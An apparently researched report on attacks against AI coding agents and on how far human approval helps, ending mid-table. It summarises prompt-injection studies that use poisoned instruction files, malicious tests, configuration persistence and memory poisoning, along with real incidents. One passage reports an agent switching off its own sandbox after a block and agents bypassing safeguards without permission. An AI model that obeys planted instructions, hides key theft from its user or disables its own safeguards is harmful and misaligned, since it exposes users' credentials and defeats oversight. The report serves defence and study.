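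Anthropic published these numbers, along with the finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts, to support a product decision. It therefore had reason to choose figures that make manual approval look weak. But the numbers also show its own customers switching off a protection it built, which is unflattering, and nothing suggests that the counts are wrong.

### How the default changed during 2026

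At the start of 2026, new Claude Code users still began in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March. Anthropic's weekly digests and changelog give the dates of most of the changes that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a preview on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | It reaches the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | It reaches customers who use Claude through other cloud providers |
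| 10 July | It leaves preview and is available to all users |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | It becomes the default for interactive sessions through other providers or with telemetry off |
| 28 September | It becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |

In an update of 22 October, Anthropic said the same default would reach most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

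People who had already chosen another default keep it, though many are asked once whether they want to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The change reduces oversight for some developers but not all. A developer who read each prompt carefully loses a human check unless they switch back. One who had allowed every Python command may gain a check, because auto mode suspends rules that broad. Someone who moves from bypass mode, which has almost no review, gains a reviewer.

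Auto mode also affects how often the agent stops. In the February study, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question brought a person back to the session, but Anthropic now says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking unless the user's request explicitly relies on such questions. Turns will probably get longer, giving people fewer chances to notice a problem. Having fewer questions may matter less for attacks than for honest mistakes, since an agent that takes a planted instruction for its user's wish has little reason to ask about it.

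The February figures on supervision therefore describe an earlier arrangement. They show people moving from manual approval to auto-approval as they gained experience, but most new users now begin with auto-approval, so researchers could no longer observe a rise from 20% to 40%. The product is still changing quickly. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked his guide against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November, about six weeks after the last change in the table. He counted 41 pages added and 29 removed since his previous edition, checked in late August.

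### Unattended runs and compromised ones

All the turn lengths and approval rates above come from interactive sessions, in which a person started the work and could type a reply. The June study left out non-interactive use, which includes the least supervised runs and which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. One customer in Anthropic's August announcement, the self-driving company Nuro, leaves research agents working overnight in auto mode and has people review the finished changes in the morning. If no one checks on the agents during the night, the run is much like the unchecked eight-hour session in the earlier example.

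Developers who use OpenAI's Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot may behave differently from Claude Code users. Those products have their own defaults and ways of asking for approval, so figures such as the 25% of sessions in bypass mode may not apply to them.

These studies also don't measure compromise. They don't count how many outside files and web pages an agent read, how many contained planted instructions, or how often the agent followed them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public API were irreversible. That is reassuring about ordinary work, but an attacker with the same access could choose irreversible actions on purpose.

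Even when harmful activity appears in the records, it is hard to tell whether it was a real attack. Claude scored groups of similar API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. In one of the riskiest groups, which averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, agents built hidden ways to steal access keys and disguised them as normal features. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests but can't confirm this from the records. To protect privacy, it also drops any group of actions that too few customers share, so an attack on a single company would probably not show up.

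## Controlled attacks: what planted instructions and altered settings can make an agent do

In a controlled attack, researchers plant hostile material and count how often the agent acts on it, a rate they can't get from usage records. Success rates in these experiments range from zero to over 80%, depending on the model, the software around it and which files the attacker can write to.

### Poisoned instruction files in Cursor and Copilot

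Developers often download ready-made instruction files that hold coding rules for a particular language or framework. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an outsider has altered one. They planted 314 different malicious instructions in five of these files, one per test, then asked the agent to tidy up a matching project. The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, and both editors ran every command without asking for approval. Each test ran once and lasted at most three minutes.

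When Cursor selected the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The researchers also compared editors and models on one project. The paper gives two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
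| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was much easier to hijack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the harness matters as well as the model.

An attack counted as a success if the agent ran the intended command, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes did finish. On average, attacks that gathered information about the machine worked 91.1% of the time, attacks on passwords and keys 68.2%, attempts to gain lasting access 62.7%, and attempts to send data out 55.6%. Listing a machine's settings does far less damage than giving an attacker lasting access, so the overall success rate mixes minor and serious outcomes.

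The researchers also reran 20 of the attacks with different wording. Changing the developer's request made little difference, and 15 to 19 attacks still succeeded each time. But one change to the attacker's wording cut the successes to zero, and another cut them to one. A success rate measured with a single wording may therefore be far from what a patient attacker could achieve.

These figures are for products from mid-2025. The range of 41% to 84% in Liu and colleagues' 2026 article comes from the same tests. Attacks through instruction files still seem to work. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports high success rates for a newer attack of this kind, and finds that leading detection tools don't reliably recognise the malicious files.

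### Newer models resist planted instructions better than planted code

Newer experiments have mostly used other products, so they don't show how much Cursor and Copilot have improved. In these experiments, some recent models rarely follow simple planted instructions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, put the same fixed text into different project files and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. In coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never carried out the planted instruction. GPT-5.6 did so in 0.6% of those runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.0%.

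The location of the text mattered too. GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a README or TODO file, where projects usually keep their real guidance, 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in a code or data file.

Attacks can succeed more often than they do in tests that use fixed text. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write attacks by practising on the older GPT-4o, then tested it against GPT-5.4 in office-type tasks such as banking and booking travel. Its attacks succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard attacks never worked. They didn't test it against Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

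An attacker also doesn't need to persuade the model if the agent will run the attacker's code anyway. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4 on 20 real projects that contained malicious code. The attacker could change any file in the project but had no access to the user's machine. An attack succeeded if the agent's work caused a planted secret to reach the researchers' server.

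| Task given to Codex | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When a user asks an agent to run tests and the test files are malicious, running them is enough to leak the secret. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have leaked it too. A permission prompt probably would not have helped much, because the user had asked for the tests to be run. This is an inference, since the study didn't vary permission settings.

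Adding security rules to Codex's instructions made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. The warning often came after the malicious code had run. Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in an agent called OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The overall rates differed, but in every case running the tests produced the most successful attacks and the fewest warnings.

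### Configuration files that keep running the attacker's command

A planted instruction can do lasting damage if it leads the agent to alter a configuration file that runs commands. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on nine combinations of agent and code editor. In the scenario, the attacker publishes a copy of a useful tool with altered installation instructions. A developer asks the agent to install it, and the agent adds the attacker's command to the file that controls how the tool starts. The tool works normally, but the command runs every time the tool starts. In the full demonstration, the researchers gained remote control of a test laptop.

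The command ran in eight of the nine combinations and failed only in Cursor, although the paper's abstract reports success in all nine. The researchers suspect that Cursor filtered the form of command they used, and they think other configuration files in Cursor are still open to attack. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so it shows that the attack was possible on these products in 2025 but not how often it would work. Microsoft and ByteDance confirmed the flaw in their products.

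The attack needed one to five user approvals when auto-approval was off. When it was on, six of the eight affected combinations needed no approvals and one needed a single approval. The eighth, Copilot in the JetBrains editors, offered no auto-approval. *Takedown* (2025) found more generally that an attacker who can write to an agent's settings file can remove the approval requirement.

Even a developer who reads the approval prompts may not see the danger. Several agents summarised the job as installing a package and editing a configuration file, which the developer had asked for, but didn't show what they would write into the file. The researchers counted how many approvals the attack required, not how many real developers would have given, so a suspicious user might have stopped it.

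In a survey of 124 users of AI code editors, 80% were very willing to let an agent set up a development environment from a README file, or had already done so. More than 31% turned on auto-approval for long automated tasks. The participants came from developer communities and academic forums, so they may not represent developers in general.

### Build pipelines that take instructions from the change under review

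In a build pipeline, an outsider may be able to supply the agent's instruction file directly. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that review pull requests or sort incoming bug reports. In real but temporary GitHub repositories, they ran 11 attacks against five automated workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and repeated each attack five times. The attacker was a stranger who could open a pull request or post a comment, and nobody had to approve the runs.

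When someone opens a pull request, the pipeline downloads the proposed files for the agent to review. If those files include a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the agent loads it as trusted project guidance before it reads the rest of the change. A stranger can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing their change before anyone has accepted it into the project.

The researchers used the instruction file to make agents leak an access key or overlook a security flaw in the proposed code. Both attacks worked on seven of the nine models tested. Text in the pull request's description or in a bug report was much less effective, and six of the nine models resisted every attack that used it. In ten of 14 matched comparisons, the instruction file worked and the description did not.

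Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and original GPT-5 fell for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also fell for both, so newer models aren't always more resistant. Five failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, since Isbarov and colleagues calculate that they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. GPT-5.4 also leaked secrets in nearly half of the test-running tasks in *Beyond the Payload*, so a model that resists planted instructions can still be vulnerable to planted code.

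The attack on the agent's judgment is especially hard to block because it needs no suspicious command. Claude noticed the security flaw when the planted file was absent, but its review treated the faulty code as acceptable when the file was present. The researchers tried defences against nine of their attacks. A one-line change to how the pipeline stored its access key stopped three with no drawback. When they also restricted the agent's tools and removed instruction files from the download, only two attacks still worked, but one of five legitimate review tasks failed. Refusing automated review to outsiders stopped all nine, but the pipeline was there to provide that service.

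Two of the attacks on Claude Code also worked outside GitHub, succeeding in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The result for the theft of Google's API key applies more narrowly, because the researchers changed the Gemini workflow to let pull requests from strangers trigger runs with access to the repository's secrets. A repository with the stricter setting would not expose that key in this way.

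### What approval can stop, and what survives the session

Manual approval would offer some protection against the commands in *Your AI, My Shell*, since a developer might recognise an attempt to read passwords. The paper also tested whether an attacker could avoid the approval prompt by changing the planted text so that the agent would write the harmful command into the project's source code. The agent did so in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). The command would then run when the developer next started the program. No developers took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have noticed the command before running the program.

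The routes differ in how much approval helps and in what they leave behind:

| Route | Would approving each action help? | What can remain afterward |
|---|---|---|
| An altered instruction file makes the agent run a command | Yes, if the developer recognises the command as harmful | The altered file and anything the command installed |
| The agent writes a harmful command into source code | Only if the developer reads the new code before running it | The harmful code |
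| The project's own tests are malicious | Probably little, because the user asked for them | The malicious tests |
| The agent adds a command to a configuration file | Sometimes, but the prompt may not show the command | A command that runs again by itself |
| A pull request brings its own instruction file | Yes, if a maintainer refuses to start the run | A leaked key, or a flaw that the review missed |

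An attack on the agent's memory can also outlast the session. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files using outside text, but harmful instructions already in those files could affect both the current session and later ones. Results varied a lot by model and by what the attacker wanted. These agents seem to trust what is already in their memory files, so copying someone else's instruction file is risky.

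In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured each step by which hostile content in one session can affect an agent's actions in the next. They tested a general-purpose assistant instead of a coding agent. They gave it hostile content, ended the session, erased the conversation and began a new session with an innocent request. Averaged over five models and 486 test cases, the hostile content entered storage 77.4% of the time. When the content was stored, the agent read it back 86.3% of the time, and when the agent read it back, it acted on it 64.6% of the time. All three steps occurred in 41.9% of cases.

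The 77.4% figure seems to conflict with *Bad Memory*'s finding that outside text rarely gets into memory, but differences between the tests could explain this. Xie and colleagues delivered the hostile content as a request to the agent, and much of it was false information, which looks more worth saving than an order does. False facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, and attempts to change the agent's actions succeeded 35.5% of the time. Their models also included a small one from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B. *Bad Memory* is the closer guide to current coding agents.

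### Does an attack work better in a longer session?

None of these experiments followed an agent through hours of work. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of task length by joining short programming exercises into longer tasks. When the agent read a planted instruction, the attack succeeded 23.8% of the time in single exercises, 12.2% in tasks combining two or three, and 10.7% in those combining four or five. The difference between the shortest and longest tasks is too large to be due to chance.

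Each planted instruction was therefore less likely to work in a longer task, contrary to the usual worry. This could be because the agent had more legitimate work to attend to, or because the mix of files differed. README and TODO files are the most dangerous places for planted text, so if they made up a larger share of the files in the short tasks, the average success rate there would be higher even if length had no effect.

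The total risk may still rise. If a task with four or five exercises exposes the agent to four or five times as many hostile files, and each is 45% as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks roughly doubles. This assumes hostile files are spread evenly through the work, which Guo and colleagues didn't test, since they planted text in one place at a time.

They also tested whether it matters when the agent reads the planted text. In 1,440 runs of an office task with GPT-5.4, they varied the order in which the agent read four sources. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of runs when the hostile source came first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when it came third and 4.9% when it came last. Those differences could easily be chance. In the small GPT-4o-mini experiment described earlier, the success rate fell steeply after the first tool result. The newer test deserves more weight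 because it is much larger and uses a better model, but an agent would read far more than four sources in a day's work.

Length is also hard to define. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent determined the outcome. Repeated failures can also stretch a task from 20 operations to 80, so an experiment that compared long sessions with short ones might be comparing struggling agents with successful ones.

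*AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for attacks spread over many turns, includes one that breaks a malicious task into parts and connects each to the user's real work through plausible intermediate steps. Agents typically notice a blunt order to do something unrelated, and this attack is meant to avoid such an abrupt change. A longer session gives the attacker more turns for these steps, but it also gives someone more chances to notice. Until researchers vary session length while keeping the work and the attacker the same, the link between duration and harm remains an inference from how much agents read and how long they go unchecked.

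### What success rates leave out

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 43 real attacks on GitHub and replayed them against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, but a small, fast one complied in about one case in five. Developers often choose such models to handle every new bug report because they are cheap to run. The test allowed only one response per attack, and two of the models that never complied often gave no answer, so the results don't predict how deployed agents would behave. Laboratory tests also can't measure how often attacks reach an agent in everyday use.

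The forty-three attacks show that people are trying to compromise agents, but we can't tell from them what share of the material on GitHub is hostile, which the earlier exposure formula requires. The number of possible targets is also uncertain. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent for GitHub in September 2026, but we can't tell from such a search how many run automatically on strangers' pull requests.

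Success rates also don't show which passwords and keys an attacker could reach in a real session. *Beyond the Payload* put a secret on the test machine before each run, so there was always something to steal. A real session may have nothing worth stealing, or it may have the keys to a company's servers.

Simulated tools can miss attacks that work and predict success for attacks that fail. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three widely used simulations on 69 possible attacks, 14 of which worked on the real system. Two simulations missed all 14. The third missed ten and also predicted success for eight attacks that the real system blocked. The simulations lacked, for example, stored keys to leak and network restrictions to stop data from leaving. None was built to imitate build pipelines, so these results don't discredit them for other uses, but they do show that an attack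 success rate from a simulated environment may not apply to a particular company's setup.

These tests also leave out the developer who might notice an attack while watching the session. They mostly record whether the agent acted or warned its user. The agent's warnings are an unreliable substitute for a developer watching. When GPT-5.4 didn't carry out a planted instruction in Guo and colleagues' office-type tasks, it explicitly flagged or rejected the instruction only 33.2% of the time and otherwise ignored it. A developer whose agent had resisted an attack would usually not learn about it, and so would have no reason to remove the hostile file.

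## Case reports: compromised coding agents and whether supervision would have helped

Reports of real attacks show what attackers targeted and how quickly anyone noticed. They rarely include the agent's permission setting, so we usually have to infer from how the attack unfolded whether closer supervision would have stopped it. Here, an attentive person is a developer who reads every permission prompt and follows the agent's output, but doesn't inspect the code of every tool they install.

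### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for its customers, reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. The attacker had written the file for Codex and disguised it as ordinary engineering guidelines. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that the agent was using Downloads as its working directory, where agents look for instruction files.

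Forever assumes that the file came from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, but it couldn't confirm this. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, although Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* notes that this depends on the browser and its settings.

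Forever's software caught the agent mid-session, before the attack did meaningful damage. The file could have been there much longer. It named a package, function-color, that belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The Help Net Security account doesn't give the customer's permission setting or list the passwords and keys the agent could reach.

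Forever then tried the file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), which dates Forever's post to 22 October, Codex added a new tool connection to its own settings and installed the attacker's package before starting on the user's task. It ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once.

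The altered settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. A developer could run one short session in Downloads, then give the attacker a foothold in the company's main project by opening it in Codex the next day.

An attentive person would have had a good chance of stopping the attack in that first session. The settings change and the installation both came before the requested work, which should look odd for a request such as renaming files. But the planted file was 13 KB of dull setup guidance, and a hurried developer might have accepted both steps as preparation. There was less to notice in later sessions because the attacker's command was already part of the agent's normal start-up.

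This assumes that a prompt would have appeared. Codex's default sandbox protects the agent's configuration folders, so the 90% figure may not apply to default settings, and Playtech says success depends on configuration and permissions. An agent may also get around its own limits. Help Net Security describes a separate Forever test in which Cursor's sandbox blocked a planted command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the planted text told it to. Gal Weizman, a Forever researcher, said that in the Downloads research, agents had also bypassed safeguards without asking permission.

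### The different attack on Claude Code

Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool, so it used a different attack, a CLAUDE.md file that asked the agent to save a small settings change. The change was presented as a company's internal gateway, but it would send Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Claude saved the change in about 50% of tests. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

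The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the researchers' server could pose as the AI model and send Claude Code commands to run. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the original session. Help Net Security quotes them as saying the 50% figure refers to the settings change, whereas Mynavi News applies it to running the attacker's code. The first reading is more likely because it fits the lower figure for running code in the original session.

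The two success rates don't measure how much safer Claude Code is than Codex, because the attacks used different files and had different aims. Claude Code also normally asks a person to approve this kind of settings change. An attentive person could refuse, but someone who had just joined a company might well believe that the company had an internal gateway.

Forever sells software that monitors agents, and its conclusion that companies should watch the agent as well as the user supports that business. The press accounts give percentages without the number of attempts. Clubic reports that the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration in which a page delivered a harmless file, but this confirms only the download step. Forever's usage figures come from its own customers, about half of whom sometimes run an agent in the Downloads folder. Claude Code had started there more than 1,300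 times, but without the total number of sessions, we can't tell how common this is.

Weizman and his colleague Omer Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. That seems too generous to the vendors, since Claude Code already ignores bypass mode when a project selects it, and vendors could put similar limits on changes that redirect an agent's traffic or affect every project on the computer.

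### A tampered extension that ran before the agent did anything

On 29 October 2026, a week after Forever's post, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the Cursor editor's marketplace. It was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected.

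Approval prompts could not have stopped this attack, because it involved no tool call by the model that a person or a classifier could have rejected. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the extension's normal start-up and without any action by the user. Opening the editor for a minute therefore exposed a developer as much as leaving an agent running all day.

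The code tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to log in later. It also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names of up to 40 stored values that looked like passwords or access keys. The values themselves stayed on the machine, but an attacker could use the names to decide which computers were worth returning to.

Mistakes in the malicious code limited the damage. The attacker could not have logged in to most Mac and Windows machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights to switch on the remote-login service. It still installed the attacker's login key and start-up scripts and sent out the machine's details. The figure of 5,000 is therefore the maximum number of users exposed, and a poor guide to how many machines the attacker could enter. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) notes that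 the number of working backdoors is unknown.

Researchers at Phorion, a Mac security company, were the first to notice suspicious activity on users' computers. Cursor removed the extension, closed its marketplace while it checked for other tampering, and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which cut off the attacker's existing connection. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the scripts it had left behind, so Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines and replace every password and key accessible from them.

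Checking the publisher's name would not have helped either, because the extension came from Anthropic's verified account. According to Mynavi News, Microsoft said Anthropic had confirmed that its own systems were not breached. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* points out that Cursor did not explain how the intruder got in. Waiting a day before installing updates would have worked better than closer reading, because the bad version was available for only 11 hours.

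Phorion first reported finding the extension on Open VSX, a marketplace that serves several editors, but Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security disputes that the version there was compromised. If Phorion was right, Cursor's figure of 5,000 would leave out users of other editors.

Other tampered tools have caused greater confirmed harm. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor, as the security company Kaspersky reported in July 2025. The developer could see that the fake did none of the work it promised, but the tampered Claude Code extension had no such visible sign because the rest of it looked like the standard version.

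A companion tool for Codex also kept working while it stole from its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* says it took login tokens, including some that never expire. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, the company that discovered the theft, told Dataconomy that for the past month the tool had sent tokens to the attacker every time it started. The tool's public code on GitHub looked clean, but the packaged version that people installed did not, so a careful developer who read the source beforehand would have been falsely reassured.

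### Malware that uses the agent or changes its settings

An attacker who can already run code on a machine can choose the agent's permission setting. In July 2025, an outsider added code to Amazon's Q extension for VS Code. The code was meant to launch Amazon's agent without approvals and have it delete files and cloud resources, but Amazon said an error stopped it from running. In August, malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of software build tools, launched coding agents they found on developers' machines with the permission checks off and prompted them to search for wallets and keys. Always using Manual mode did not protect developers, because the malware started its own session. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised update to the coding agent Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, without any further action by the user.

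Other malware changes the settings of the agent a developer already uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, in at least 19 npm packages. The worm stole credentials and added hidden MCP connections to several AI coding tools. Those connections contained instructions for the assistant to collect more keys without drawing attention.

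The second part of that attack started immediately in build pipelines but waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines. Someone could have watched a developer's machine for the whole session in which the package arrived, even an eight-hour one, without seeing this second part. The first theft took only seconds, so neither a short session nor a check at the end of the day would have prevented it, although an early check might have limited the later spread.

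In May 2026, a related worm planted commands in Claude Code and VS Code that reran its credential stealer each time either program started. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI &amp; More Packages* (2026) adds that, as a fallback, the worm saved stolen data to repositories under an author name that looked like Claude's. Developers used to seeing an agent's name on changes could easily overlook these.

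On 8 July, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, and the attackers adapted. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) describes a wave less than a month later that used configuration files instead, so that malicious code ran when someone opened a repository or began an agent session. For this kind of attack, the number of times an agent starts matters more than how long it runs, so splitting one long session into many short ones would give the attacker's code more chances to run.

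Careful reading can also fail when instructions are hidden. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* describes attackers who used invisible characters to hide instructions in CLAUDE.md files and Cursor's rule files. They proposed changes to three AI projects, LangChain, LlamaIndex and MetaGPT. A maintainer who read all the visible text in a poisoned file would have missed the instructions, although an attentive user might still have noticed what the agent did next. Attackers also target automated reviewers. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* reports that the same family of worms now carries instructions meant to get past AI-based security scanners.

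Supervision matters in some of these cases because a person or an agent has to install the first bad package. If an agent picks a package with a misspelled name, a person who reads the command may spot the mistake. Reading the command wouldn't have helped with the May worm, which spread through genuine packages with valid proof of where they were built.

### When a bad recommendation led to an infection across a company

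The most damaging case in which the assistant itself played a part comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and is summarised in The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026). At an unnamed software company, an attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and the recommendation was accepted in the session. The package stole the developer's GitHub login tokens.

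The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, stealing passwords, keys and the source code of its products. They also poisoned a package published under the company's own name, and another employee installed it, causing a second infection. The attacker therefore got further than the first developer's access allowed, partly because colleagues trusted the company's own software.

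Mandiant's public case study doesn't give the date of the attack or explain how the attacker took over the session. The Hacker News doesn't report whether the developer or an automatic setting accepted the recommendation. If the developer did, human approval was in place and failed. A person approving an installation sees the package's name, but the name alone may not reveal that the package is malicious.

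A developer who had looked up the package might have found something suspicious, or a plausible page the attacker had prepared. Mandiant recommends checking suggested packages against an approved list and keeping long-lived keys out of reach of editor extensions, neither of which depends on a developer recognising an attack as it happens.

*Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It*, a second-hand blog post from fixvibecode, describes an attack in which a repository's configuration prompted an agent in Cursor to download and run a program that steals credentials. The security company Field Effect detected the attack on 23 April. The theft reportedly happened less than two minutes after the first download, though details from a second-hand source need caution. If the timing is right, a developer who checked on the agent every ten minutes would usually have been too late, but one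 who had to approve the download could have prevented the theft.

### Malicious files whose victims are unknown

Security companies also find hostile files without knowing whether anyone used them. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes several that people submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. One was a skill, a set of instructions that teaches an agent a particular task. It told the agent to send out access keys under the pretext of maintenance and not to tell the user. No security scanner had flagged it in nearly two months.

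Permission prompts would offer a better chance of noticing the theft than the agent's closing message, provided that sending the data required one.

Two settings files redirected Claude Code's requests to outside companies' servers, much like the change in Forever's test. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also found that the settings suppressed cost warnings and error reports. But one of the server addresses contains the word "cheap", so some users may have chosen the service to save money. The files show that this redirection exists outside of tests, but not that an attacker installed the settings on anyone's machine.

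### Two demonstrations by researchers

In June 2026, Tenet Security demonstrated an attack it calls "agentjacking", which used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Outsiders can submit false reports because the credential for sending them is public by design. An agent asked to fix recent errors may receive an attacker's text and run the command it contains (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*).

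Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop the attack. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry credentials would let an outsider submit reports. Many of them may not connect an agent to Sentry, so applying the 85% rate to this total would not show how many could be hijacked. Tenet, like Forever, specialises in securing AI agents.

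An approval prompt would help less here than in the Downloads case. The planted text looked the same as Sentry's own advice, and the developer had asked the agent to fix the errors. To refuse the command, the developer would have to recognise that an apparently official fix was unusual.

The other demonstration, Plugin4Shell, concerned a flaw in how agents verified their plugins. Marketplaces can lock a plugin to one reviewed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI failed to check that the code they installed matched that version. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report a normal installation.

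Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without any action by the user. Close supervision would have helped little, because the agent's report was wrong. AIR Security built working demonstrations in May 2026, reported the flaw in June and published it in September. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their products. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by publication, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it. Trent describes demonstrations of the flaw but doesn't mention any victims.

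### Why published cases can't give a rate

A case becomes public only if someone detects it and decides to report it. Forever found the planted file because its customer was already using monitoring software. The same attack on an unmonitored computer might never have been discovered. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent quiet attacks, while new or dramatic ones get more coverage. Several news sites reported the Downloads case, but it was one incident.

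Published cases also leave out some of the successes of human supervision. When a developer refuses a strange command, there is usually no incident to investigate, and the developer may never learn that an attacker was behind it. Published cases therefore overrepresent attacks that people missed or could not have stopped. They can show that approval prompts fail against certain kinds of attack, but not how often the prompts work.

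The missing permission settings matter for the same reason. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. If a complete list of compromises showed that half happened in those sessions, bypass sessions would be compromised three times as often as others, though riskier work could explain some of the difference. No such list exists, and the published cases are too few and too selective to replace one.

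Counts of malicious skills don't show what share of agents attackers took over, because one popular skill could reach thousands of developers while another reached nobody. Trent cites an analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%, and another study in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue. The second figure is much higher partly because it includes accidental flaws, such as exposed passwords.

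Download counts have a similar weakness. MyBroadband reports that a malicious package aimed at Claude Code had 207 downloads when researchers described it and 435 by the time npm removed it. Some of those downloads may have come from security companies examining the package.

### The real cases side by side

Human approval could have helped when the agent had to take a visible and unusual step, such as changing its own settings or installing a package nobody had asked for, but not when malicious software ran outside the agent's permission system. In several cases a person would have had only one useful chance to refuse, because the attacker's access later renewed itself. The table leaves out the demonstrations and the files without known victims, and its last column is a judgment based on how each attack worked.

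| Case | Entry point | What could remain | Time to detection | Confirmed damage | Could an attentive person have stopped it? |
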